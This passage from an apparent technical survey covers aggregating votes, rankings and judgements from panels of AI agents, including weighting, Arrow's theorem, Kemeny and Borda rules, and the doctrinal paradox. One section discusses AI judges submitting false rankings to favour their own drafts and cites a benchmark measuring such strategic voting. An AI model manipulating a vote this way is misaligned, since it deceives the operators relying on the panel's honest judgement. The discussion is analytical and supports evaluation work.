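Weighting helps less when the agents are similarly good. Ai and colleagues estimated weights without labels for four fairly strong models, including GPT-4o. Compared with a majority vote, weighting raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% at predicting which of two responses people prefer, and from 85.2% to 85.8% at predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4%, but the best single model scored 91.0%. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, better weighting closed at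 most 11% of the gap between the accuracy of the real vote and that of a vote in which the judges' errors were independent.

Two further results from Ai and colleagues show the effect of shared errors. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the majority vote. Adding four weaker models also lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on MMLU from 90.4% to about 88.6%. If the weights had been correct and the errors independent, adding models could not have lowered accuracy, because the rule would have given a useless model no weight.

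### The surprisingly popular answer

The operator can also ask each agent how confident it is and weight its vote accordingly, which helps only if agents are more confident when they are right. Another option is to ask each agent to predict how the others will vote. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the agents predicted.

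Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia. Suppose that 80% of voters say "yes" and expect 95% of all voters to say "yes". The other 20% know the correct answer is "no", but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". "Yes" gets 80% of the vote, less than predicted, and "no" gets 20%, more than predicted, so the rule picks "no", the correct minority answer.

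The rule needs a minority that knows the truth and expects to lose the vote, but a mistaken minority can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of voters hold a false fringe belief and expect 20% to share it, while everyone else expects 2%. The average prediction is 3.8%, below the actual 10%, so the fringe belief is surprisingly popular.

A panel of repeated runs of one model seems unlikely to meet the requirement. All the runs have the same knowledge, so a run that gives the right answer has no special reason to expect the others to miss it. Different models could contain an informed minority. If their errors are merely independent, however, Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer has at least as large an average lead under a plain majority as under the surprisingly popular rule. In their simulation of four agents with accuracies from 60% to 90% on two-option questions, the majority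 was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%. (They calculated the expected votes from the agents' answers to other questions instead of asking for predictions.)

### Five rules without an outside check

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether signals like these can identify the correct answer when nothing outside the panel can check it. They used five models with downloadable weights, from 4 to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of questions with two possible answers: 35 very hard academic yes-or-no questions from HLE, and 100 each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set about events after the models' training.

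For each type of request, each model answered every question 25 times at each of two levels of randomness. The researchers also pooled the five models into panels with 125 votes. They compared five rules:

- the majority vote
- the answer with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular each agent expected its answer to be
- the surprisingly popular answer

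No rule was reliably better than a single answer. The table gives the range across models at the higher level of randomness.

| Questions | Average single answer | Majority of 25 | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% | 8–29% |
| BoolQ | 61–80% | 61–80% | 62–84% | 60–82% |
| Com2Sense | 52–76% | 28–77% | 34–72% | 33–75% |
| Future events | 49–53% | 45–54% | 47–54% | 48–52% |

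Stated confidence correlated with agreement nearly as strongly as with accuracy, so weighting votes by it tended to strengthen whatever most agents already believed. The models also predicted one another's answers much better than they judged which answers were right.

On HLE the surprise signal was reversed. The answer that was less popular than predicted was right 80% of the time. (An appendix says the surprisingly popular rule produced large gains on HLE, but the results contradict this.) The reversal is not very remarkable, because HLE's creators tested candidate questions on leading models and discarded those the models answered correctly. With only two options, models tend to pick the wrong answer on the questions that remain, so reversing almost any rule would score well. The set also has only 35 questions.

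The Com2Sense results are also odd. For three of the four models tested, the majority was more than 20 points less accurate than the average single answer. This could happen only if many of the wrong majorities were narrow. Narrow majorities should often change when the sampling is repeated, yet the most common answer differed between the two levels of randomness in only 1.5% of cases. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the researchers extracted or counted the answers.

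Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also ran tests on mathematics, using 128 problems each from MATH and the AIME competition, with 200 answers to each problem. When the most common answer on MATH was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME the figure was 20% to 63%. When several models got a MATH problem wrong, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

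In a final experiment, they gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score allows for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter cannot explain the agreement, and something in the strings must have led the models to similar choices. Different models can therefore agree without any shared knowledge, though the experiment cannot show how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

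### What the experiment leaves open

Two-option questions may be among the least favourable cases for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard them as the most favourable. Voting often succeeds in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but on a yes-or-no question they are all the same. The paper attributes the success in mathematics to outside checkers, but self-consistency only counts answers and uses no outside checker.

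The basic prompt also asked for only a yes or no, and voting has helped more when models reason before answering. None of the five models was among the strongest of its time, and stronger ones might be better at recognising what they do not know. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by up to ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed gains as small as those Ai and colleagues found.

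None of the five rules weighted votes by skill, either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that no rule based on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably find the truth when errors are correlated. Yet Rozza and colleagues used agreement alone to improve on their best model, even though their models shared errors. Votes therefore do contain information about which agents are more skilled, at least when the agents differ enough. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' conclusion is strongest for unanimous panels, because the votes look the same whether the panel is right or wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a standard measure of disagreement is zero in both cases.

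### Overruling the majority with more information

Other methods look at how the agents reached their answers. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the single dissenter was right on 175 of them. Always siding with the dissenter would have given the wrong answer on the other 511, so the researchers trained a small statistical program to decide when to side with the dissenter.

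The program used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position, whether it offered new arguments and how much support each side's reasoning received. Eight of the features came from GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The program corrected 39 wrong answers and made 9 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points from 74.3%. When GPT-4o read the debates and ruled on them directly, it corrected 70 answers but made 94 right answers wrong, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

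The researchers chose a separate cut-off for overruling the majority on each of six tests, using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all six, also chosen in hindsight, the gain was 1.1 points. The five alternatives they compared with the program did not include the best of the three models answering alone, so it is unclear whether the program beats the simplest remedy for a panel of unequal agents, which is to use only the best one.

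*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports a larger gain from a trained program that chooses among three models' answers. The program scored 60.3% on average, against 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for majority vote. These figures deserve little weight because two of the paper's case studies describe a correct minority of two models, which is impossible in a panel of three.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* proposes examining the arguments only where they diverge. The system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with the same meaning, which combines the solutions into a tree. At each fork, a model compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better-supported one. In one problem, it rejected a branch that added up slices from pizzas of different sizes. An argument that five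 agents repeat forms a single branch, although the model is also given the number of agents who made it.

To stop the auditor from following the larger group, the researchers trained it on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. Across five debate systems and four tests, it beat the majority vote by about three points on average. It chose the right answer in 65% of the grade-school mathematics problems where only a minority had it, and kept 97% of the answers that the majority had right. The gains were smaller with stronger agents. On grade-school mathematics, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

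### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what information they use besides the votes on the question at hand, and in whether someone must first supply correct answers to other questions.

| Method | What it uses besides the current votes | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene's weights | The agents' votes on many other questions | No |
| Confidence weighting | Each agent's stated confidence | No |
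| Surprisingly popular answer | Each agent's prediction of the vote | No |
| Measured log-odds weights | Each agent's accuracy on test questions | Yes |
| Trained override | Features of the answers or the debate | Yes |
| AgentAuditor | The steps where the agents' reasoning diverges | Yes, to train the auditor |

When no correct answers are available for setting the weights, Dawid and Skene's method has the best evidence, provided that the agents differ in skill and the operator first removes near-copies of the same agent. Stated confidence and surprise have not proved reliable for language models.

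With even a small set of labelled questions, the operator can check whether any weighting beats the best agent. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that such a set is usually better used to adjust for every judge's errors than to cut the panel down to its most accurate members. The operator should measure the weights again whenever a model or the type of question changes.

When a disagreement depends on a step that someone can check, checking it is better than reweighting the votes. A second language model used as the checker may share the panel's mistake, as GPT-4o perhaps did when it judged the debates. A calculator, a test run of a program or the original document can settle the point however many agents are wrong.

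## Combining rankings: voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

An agent that votes for one answer doesn't reveal what it thinks of the others. A ranking does, but rankings are harder to combine than votes. Suppose that three AI judges rank three drafts of a report:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a *cycle*, so the panel has no best draft. Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century.

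An operator who compares the drafts two at a time may not notice the cycle, and whoever sets the order of the comparisons determines the winner. If A is compared with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B is compared with C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A is compared with C first, C wins and then loses to B.

Voting cycles also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures of a language model's performance as voters. On a set of logic questions, the models ranked from best to worst were GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by shortness of output. By searching through combinations of measures and models, the researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of 57 subjects.

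### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow's theorem shows that replacing pairwise majorities with a cleverer rule cannot solve the problem completely. It concerns rules that turn several voters' rankings into one collective ranking, possibly with ties. If there are at least two voters and three options, no such rule meets all five of the following conditions, which Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, define formally:

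- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a result whatever rankings the judges submit.
- *Unanimity*: if every judge ranks draft A above draft B, so does the panel.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the panel's order of A and B depends only on how each judge orders A and B. A judge who moves C up or down can't change it.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no judge whose preferences between drafts always become the panel's.
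- *Transitivity*: if the panel puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.

Pairwise majority voting meets all of these conditions except transitivity. Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule meeting the other four will, for some set of ballots, put all ten drafts in one cycle.

The *Borda count* always produces a consistent ranking, but it violates independence. With three drafts, each ballot gives two points to the draft ranked first, one to the second and none to the last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with colours, adapted here to drafts. Three judges prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Then someone adds draft C, which every judge ranks immediately below B. Three ballots now read A, B, C and two read B, C, A. A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two, so B wins, although no judge has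 changed its preference between A and B.

### Why no rule can meet all five

The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. A group of judges is *decisive* if the panel ranks one draft above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever the other judges think. By unanimity, the whole panel is decisive.

The first step shows that a group with power over one pair of drafts has power over every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on A over B even though every other judge prefers B. By independence, it will do so whenever the judges divide in this way over A and B. Now let the group's members rank the drafts in the order A, B, C, while the other judges put B first and order A and C as they like. The panel puts A above B because the group gets its way, and B above C because every judge does. By transitivity, it puts A above C. The other judges' views on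 A and C made no difference, so by independence the group always gets its way on A over C. Similar arguments with the drafts in other roles cover the remaining pairs, so the group is decisive.

The second step shows that a decisive group of two or more judges contains a smaller one. We divide the group into two parts and suppose that the first part ranks the drafts A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and any judges outside the group C, A, B, as in the opening example. The whole group prefers B to C, so the panel does too. If the panel also puts A above C, the first part has got its way against everyone else and is decisive. If it doesn't, B is above C and C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so that part is decisive.

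Repeating the second step shrinks the decisive group until it contains one judge, who is a dictator. The proof does not show how often a rule fails. Arrow said he had shown only that every system can work badly at times.

### Whether a best rule exists

None of the five conditions in Arrow's theorem requires the result to be correct, so for questions with a correct answer, the theorem does not support Tillmann's conclusion that there is no optimal way to combine agents' answers. For any given description of how the agents err, some rule has the best chance of finding the correct answer. For independent yes-or-no votes, that rule weights each vote by the log-odds that the agent is right. In the debates that Tillmann reviews, agents also mostly return a single solution each, so there are usually no rankings to combine.

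*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) applies the theorem in a similar way to agents negotiating over a fair allocation of resources. It argues that they fail to reach a perfectly fair consensus because of a mathematical limit, not a fault in their training. The theorem is more relevant here, since there is no correct answer to check a judgement of fairness against. Still, it shows only that every rule fails for some sets of rankings, so it can't explain why a particular negotiation failed. It also takes each voter's ranking as given, but negotiating agents can change their minds.

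In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) likewise separate voting to reach a compromise from voting to estimate which candidates really are better. Arrow's theorem limits the search for a compromise. Estimation treats each ballot as an imperfect reading of the truth, so it requires a description of how ballots differ from the truth.

### Estimating the true ranking

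Condorcet proposed such a description. There is a true ranking, and each judge orders each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. All the errors are independent. Suppose the judges make N pairwise judgements in total, and a possible true ranking agrees with k of them. If it is the true one, the probability of these ballots is proportional to:

pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

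This grows with k, so the most likely true ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young 2013, first printed in 1988) identified the general solution as a rule that John Kemeny had proposed for other reasons, now usually called the *Kemeny rule*.

In one example, three of seven judges rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Five prefer A to B, five prefer B to C and four prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. Together the judges make 21 pairwise judgements. The last column of the table assumes that p is 0.6 and that all six possible rankings were equally likely beforehand.

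| Possible true ranking | Judgements it agrees with | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 38% |
| B, C, A | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 | 17% |
| C, A, B | 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 | 17% |
| A, C, B | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 | 11% |
| B, A, C | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 | 11% |
| C, B, A | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 5% |

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking A, B, C and overrides the narrowest majority, the four judges who prefer C to A. This ranking is the best guess but still more likely to be wrong than right. If p were 0.7, the probability that it is right would rise to 65%. For the three judges at the start of the section, the rule correctly returns a three-way tie, because their ballots contain no evidence in favour of any draft.

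Other familiar rules are also best estimates under some pattern of errors. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for every rule that awards points by position, including plurality and Borda. It isn't true of *instant-runoff voting* as a way to pick a winner, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Suppose six judges rank three drafts B, A, C, four rank them A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is eliminated, and A beats B by seven to six. A second panel with B and C exchanged also elects A. But when the 26 judges vote together, A has eight first places against nine each for B and C, so A is eliminated first. A best estimate would still choose A, because a candidate that is the likeliest correct winner on each of two independent sets of evidence must also be the likeliest on both together.

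These results depend on independent errors. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without independence, any voting rule gives the best estimate under some description of the errors. An operator whose judges share mistakes therefore can't assume that the Kemeny rule is best. The rule is also slow for long lists, since even ten drafts have about 3.6 million possible rankings. According to *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case, but simple approximations exist.

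### Added candidates and near-copies

Some of Arrow's conditions matter less when the voters are AI agents. An operator who always follows the best agent breaks the rule against dictators but treats nobody unfairly. Violating the unanimity condition can also be justified. If every judge prefers A because of the same factual mistake, a procedure that checks the fact and picks B is better.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a harder case, because an added candidate can be real evidence. In the five-judge example, adding C made B the Borda winner. If C is a separate piece of work, its position is evidence about the other two, since all five judges put B above C and two put C above A. Under Condorcet's error model, B is then more likely than A to be the best draft if judges order a pair correctly less than about 59% of the time, while A is more likely if they are more reliable. Young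 similarly notes that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option than the majority does.

But if C is a near-copy of B, its position adds no information. The two judges who prefer B to A also prefer the copy to A, and the Borda count gives B points for beating both A and C. *Independence of clones* is the requirement that adding duplicates of a candidate should not change the winner. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the Borda count fails this requirement.

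Copies have the opposite effect under plurality voting. If five judges prefer B and four prefer A, B wins. But if there is also a copy of B, the five may split three to two between B and the copy, and A wins with four votes. When several models write almost the same draft, plurality can therefore reject an approach that most judges favour, while Borda can give it an undeserved advantage.

This matters more for AI panels than for elections, where parties can't produce new candidates at will. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out how easy it is to copy a model's responses, or a whole model, and make small changes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that the standard method of training language models on people's comparisons of responses behaves like the Borda count, so duplicate responses can also change what a model learns to prefer.

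The simplest protection is to remove near-copies before the judges see the candidates, or to accept only one candidate from each model. An operator can also use *ranked pairs*, which resists copies. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. In the seven-judge example, it accepts A over B and B over C, skips C over A, and gives the same ranking as the Kemeny rule. The Kemeny rule doesn't always resist copies, because each copy adds pairwise judgements to the count.

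Rules also differ in how sensitive they are to ordinary changes in the list of candidates. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured how much the order of the other candidates changed when one was removed. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count was the most stable of five rules and also respected majority preferences best. An operator could run the same test on a panel's past rankings, but it wouldn't show what happens when somebody adds ten copies of one draft, which the Borda count handles badly.

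### Judges with a stake in the result

Arrow's theorem assumes that the ballots are honest. But if a rule picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and at least three candidates can win, then either the rule has a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

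For example, three judges rank four drafts, and the Borda count gives three points to each judge's first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. Judge 1 wrote draft A and ranks the drafts A, B, C, D. The other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with eight points to A's seven. If judge 1 instead moves B to last place and submits A, C, D, B, then B loses two points and A wins by seven to six.

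A model that marks strangers' essays has nothing to gain from voting strategically. A model does have a stake when its own draft is a candidate, when it acts for a user who wants a particular result, or when its training rewarded it for winning such votes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) is a benchmark of whether models vote strategically under plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and other rules. The prompt gives the model its true preferences, the voting rule and everybody else's ballots. One version of the prompt stresses the importance of honest voting, while another instructs the model to cast the ballot that gives it the best achievable winner.

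Voters need information about the other ballots to manipulate a result reliably, so the operator should keep ballots hidden until all of them are in. Barring agents from ranking their own drafts is also sensible. Secrecy won't help against a judge that sincerely prefers its own model's style, and that preference can distort the result just as manipulation does.

### What ranked ballots have added in practice

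Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems of cooperating agents. Most let one agent decide or used some form of plurality voting, and none used the other ranked methods. The researchers then built a tool called GEDI to compare the rules. For each of eight models, ten runs ranked the options in multiple-choice questions from three tests. The runs also gave each option a score, and the rule known as range voting picked the option with the highest total. Averaged over the eight models, the accuracies were:

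| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 64.4% | 35.1% | 80.9% |
| Plurality | 66.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Borda count | 66.4% | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| Instant-runoff | 66.5% | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 66.5% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Range voting | 63.7% | 33.6% | 74.9% |

Voting helped a little, but the ranked rules differed from plurality by less than half a point on average. The lower places on a ballot were more useful for ruling options out. Borda and ranked pairs were among the best rules at ranking wrong answers last, which would matter to an operator who wants a shortlist. Zhao and colleagues also tried having another agent read the ballots and decide, but this usually did no better than counting them.

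These models are now several generations old, and every panel consisted of runs of a single model. Second choices may be more informative when they come from different models. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a single model, but has each run rank several possible answers after reasoning. It combines the rankings by instant-runoff, Borda or *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives a first place 1 point, a second place ½, a third place ⅓ and so on. A right answer that many runs place second can then win, provided that their first choices differ.

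A separate judge's ranking seems to add more. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, choosing the answer a judge ranked first beat majority voting on all five tests, by 4.3 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and up to 10.6 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. When the right answer was present but in the minority, the judge's choice did better than the majority on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. When most candidates were right, the majority did better on 17.6% of questions and the judge on 8.7%. Rules that combined the judge's ranking with the number of votes also beat a plain majority, reaching about 71% accuracy with the same eight candidates per question.

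### Judges that contradict themselves

Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking. AI judges often compare candidates two at a time, and a single judge can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when a judge compares three models' responses to the same instruction. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, because AI judges tend to favour a response for its position.

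GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 20.9% to 22.9%, whichever models it compared. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons probably contained little information about quality. Stronger judges may be more consistent than either model. Rewording the request doesn't seem to be enough, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports only limited improvement from six different prompts.

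The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, but the ranking of 20 models still depended on which model they used as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other made the results more reliable. They then fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each candidate a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. *Who can we trust?* (2026) has several judges make such comparisons and estimates how reliable each judge is, so that erratic judges count for less.

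An operator who finds a cycle should therefore first check whether each judge is consistent. If one judge's own comparisons form a cycle, it probably can't tell the candidates apart. Asking it for a complete ranking would hide the problem, because any list from best to worst is consistent, even a random one.

### Ways out and their costs

Majorities can't form a cycle if the judges' rankings follow certain patterns. The best-known pattern is *single-peaked* preferences. Suppose the drafts differ mainly in length, and each judge has an ideal length and likes drafts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majorities then always give a consistent ranking if the number of judges is odd. With three drafts, preferences are single-peaked exactly when at least one draft never comes last. The opening example fails this test because each draft comes last once.

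The operator can check for such a pattern but can't impose it. In Gordienko and colleagues' data, the rankings from three measures of accuracy were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases, and their majorities were always consistent. When the three measures were accuracy, speed and length, the rankings were single-peaked in only 39.8% of cases, though the majorities were still consistent in 80.8%. AI judges that all assess overall quality are probably closer to the three measures of accuracy. But a lack of cycles isn't evidence that the judges are right, because nine copies of one consistent judge never produce a cycle, even when that judge is wrong.

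Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use numerical scores, because the theorem applies only to rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes the economist Amartya Sen's finding that more rules are possible when we can compare how strong different people's preferences are. Adding up scores always gives a consistent ranking, and a new draft doesn't change the order of the old ones if their scores stay the same.

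Models use scales differently, which makes their scores hard to combine. Suppose two judges give draft A 8 out of 10 and draft B 7, while a third gives A 2 and B 9. B wins by 23 to 18, perhaps only because the third judge uses more of the scale. Dividing each judge's scores by the gap between its highest and lowest would correct for this, but one terrible new draft could then widen a judge's range and reduce its influence on the choice between A and B. It is safer to have the judges score some work of known quality and convert their scores accordingly. Range voting's poor results in the GEDI experiment suggest that weaker models, in particular, gave unreliable scores. Averages can also favour inoffensive drafts.

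A third option is to choose by lottery. A *maximal lottery* sets each candidate's chance of winning so that no candidate would beat the lottery's choice on average, with each pairwise result weighted by its margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this method because it always picks a candidate that beats every other one, if one exists, and because adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' chances. In the three-judge cycle, each draft gets a one-third chance.

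This treats the drafts fairly, but it can waste evidence when one draft really is the best. In the seven-judge example, A beats B and B beats C by three votes each, while C beats A by one. The maximal lottery picks A three times in seven, B once and C three times. Under the error model with p at 0.6, A has a 50% chance of being the best draft and C has a 22% chance. The lottery therefore finds the best draft about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing A. A lottery may also give different results when it is repeated with the same ballots.

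The operator doesn't always need a complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether one candidate beats all the others, which can happen even if there is a cycle among the rest. If none does, the operator can take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, then choose within that group by whatever matters most for the task. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. The majorities gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the method ruled out at least one model.

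## Combining claims that depend on one another

A panel can contradict itself even when it isn't ranking options. Suppose three AI agents review a change to a program, and all accept that it should be merged if and only if it meets its specification and is secure.

| | Meets the specification | Is secure | Should be merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
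| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Two reviewers accept each premise, but only reviewer 3 accepts both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and it is now called the *doctrinal paradox*.

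*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every claim passes by two votes to one. Similarly, a program could pass every item on a checklist by majority vote even though every reviewer wants to reject it.

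### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that judges two separate claims, whether both are true, and whether it is false that both are true. No rule meets all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every combination of answers in which each agent is consistent.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if agents exchange their answers.
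- *Systematicity*: the panel's verdict on a claim depends only on the agents' answers about that claim, and the same pattern of answers produces the same verdict on every claim.
- *Collective rationality*: for each claim, the panel accepts either the claim or its negation but not both, and it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

The three reviewers show why. Two of them accept that the change meets its specification, two that it is secure, and two that it should not be merged. Anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat these three claims alike. If it accepts all three, the panel contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the panel must accept that the change should be merged, which implies that the change meets its specification, a claim the panel has rejected.

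The same argument works for any larger odd panel if reviewers are added in pairs. In each pair, one reviewer accepts both premises and the other accepts neither, so support for the three claims stays equal. On an even panel, reviewers can split equally over whether to merge, and the rule must then accept both merging and not merging, or neither.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of options, while List and Pettit's concerns logically connected yes-or-no claims. List and Pettit require all agents to count equally, which is stronger than Arrow's condition that there be no dictator. Arrow requires a separate decision on each pair of options. Systematicity requires a separate decision on each claim and also the same standard for every claim. However, List and Pettit do not need Arrow's unanimity condition. They compared the theorems in a later paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility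 results compared*, and concluded that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

### Ways to avoid a contradiction

Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, because an operator need not hold a separate vote on every claim. In the *premise-based procedure*, the reviewers vote on the specification and on security, and the operator derives the conclusion from those votes, so the change in the example is merged. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, the reviewers vote only on whether to merge, and the panel rejects the change without giving a collective reason.

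A *sequential procedure* takes the claims in a fixed order and skips the vote on any claim that earlier decisions have settled. If the panel votes first on merging and then on the specification, it decides not to merge and accepts that the change meets its specification. It must then record the change as insecure, although two of the three reviewers think it is secure. If the panel votes on security second, it instead records that the change fails its specification. The order therefore determines which fault the panel tells the developer to fix.

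Groups can end up with a sequential procedure without planning to. In List and Pettit's example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. By September, those promises limit what it can consistently decide about other spending. A sequential procedure requires checking each new decision against the earlier ones. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) identifies this check as the procedure's computational bottleneck. If the claims are in ordinary prose, a language model may have to do the checking, and it may miss a contradiction.

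A *distance-based procedure* chooses the consistent set of answers that overrules the fewest individual answers. The table shows its results for the three reviewers and for a panel of seven, in which three accept both premises, two accept only the specification and two accept only security.

| Possible result | Answers overruled, three reviewers | Answers overruled, seven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
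| Meets specification, secure, merge | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |
| Meets specification, insecure, don't merge | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 |
| Fails specification, secure, don't merge | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| Fails specification, insecure, don't merge | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 |

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, adapted a procedure that artificial intelligence researchers had developed to combine collections of beliefs. It avoids the paradox because it excludes inconsistent results from the start. With three reviewers, the first three results tie. With seven, the result is to merge the change, even though four of the seven reviewers, the narrowest possible majority, opposed merging.

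The panel can also require more agreement. List and Pettit report that if a panel votes on k claims and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, the accepted claims are always consistent. For three claims, the threshold is two thirds. No claim in the opening example exceeds it, so the operator would have to refer the whole decision to someone else. For ten criteria and a verdict, the threshold is ten elevenths, so a panel of nine would have to be unanimous to accept any claim.

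Another option is to give every reviewer a veto. The panel then accepts each claim (that the change meets its specification, that it is secure, that it should be merged) only if every reviewer accepts it. This never produces a contradiction, but it violates systematicity because a single no outweighs any number of yeses. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) describes the general result. Any rule that decides these three claims separately, always respects unanimous answers and never produces a contradiction must give vetoes to some fixed group of agents, and if that group has only one member, that agent is a dictator.

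### Which procedure is more accurate

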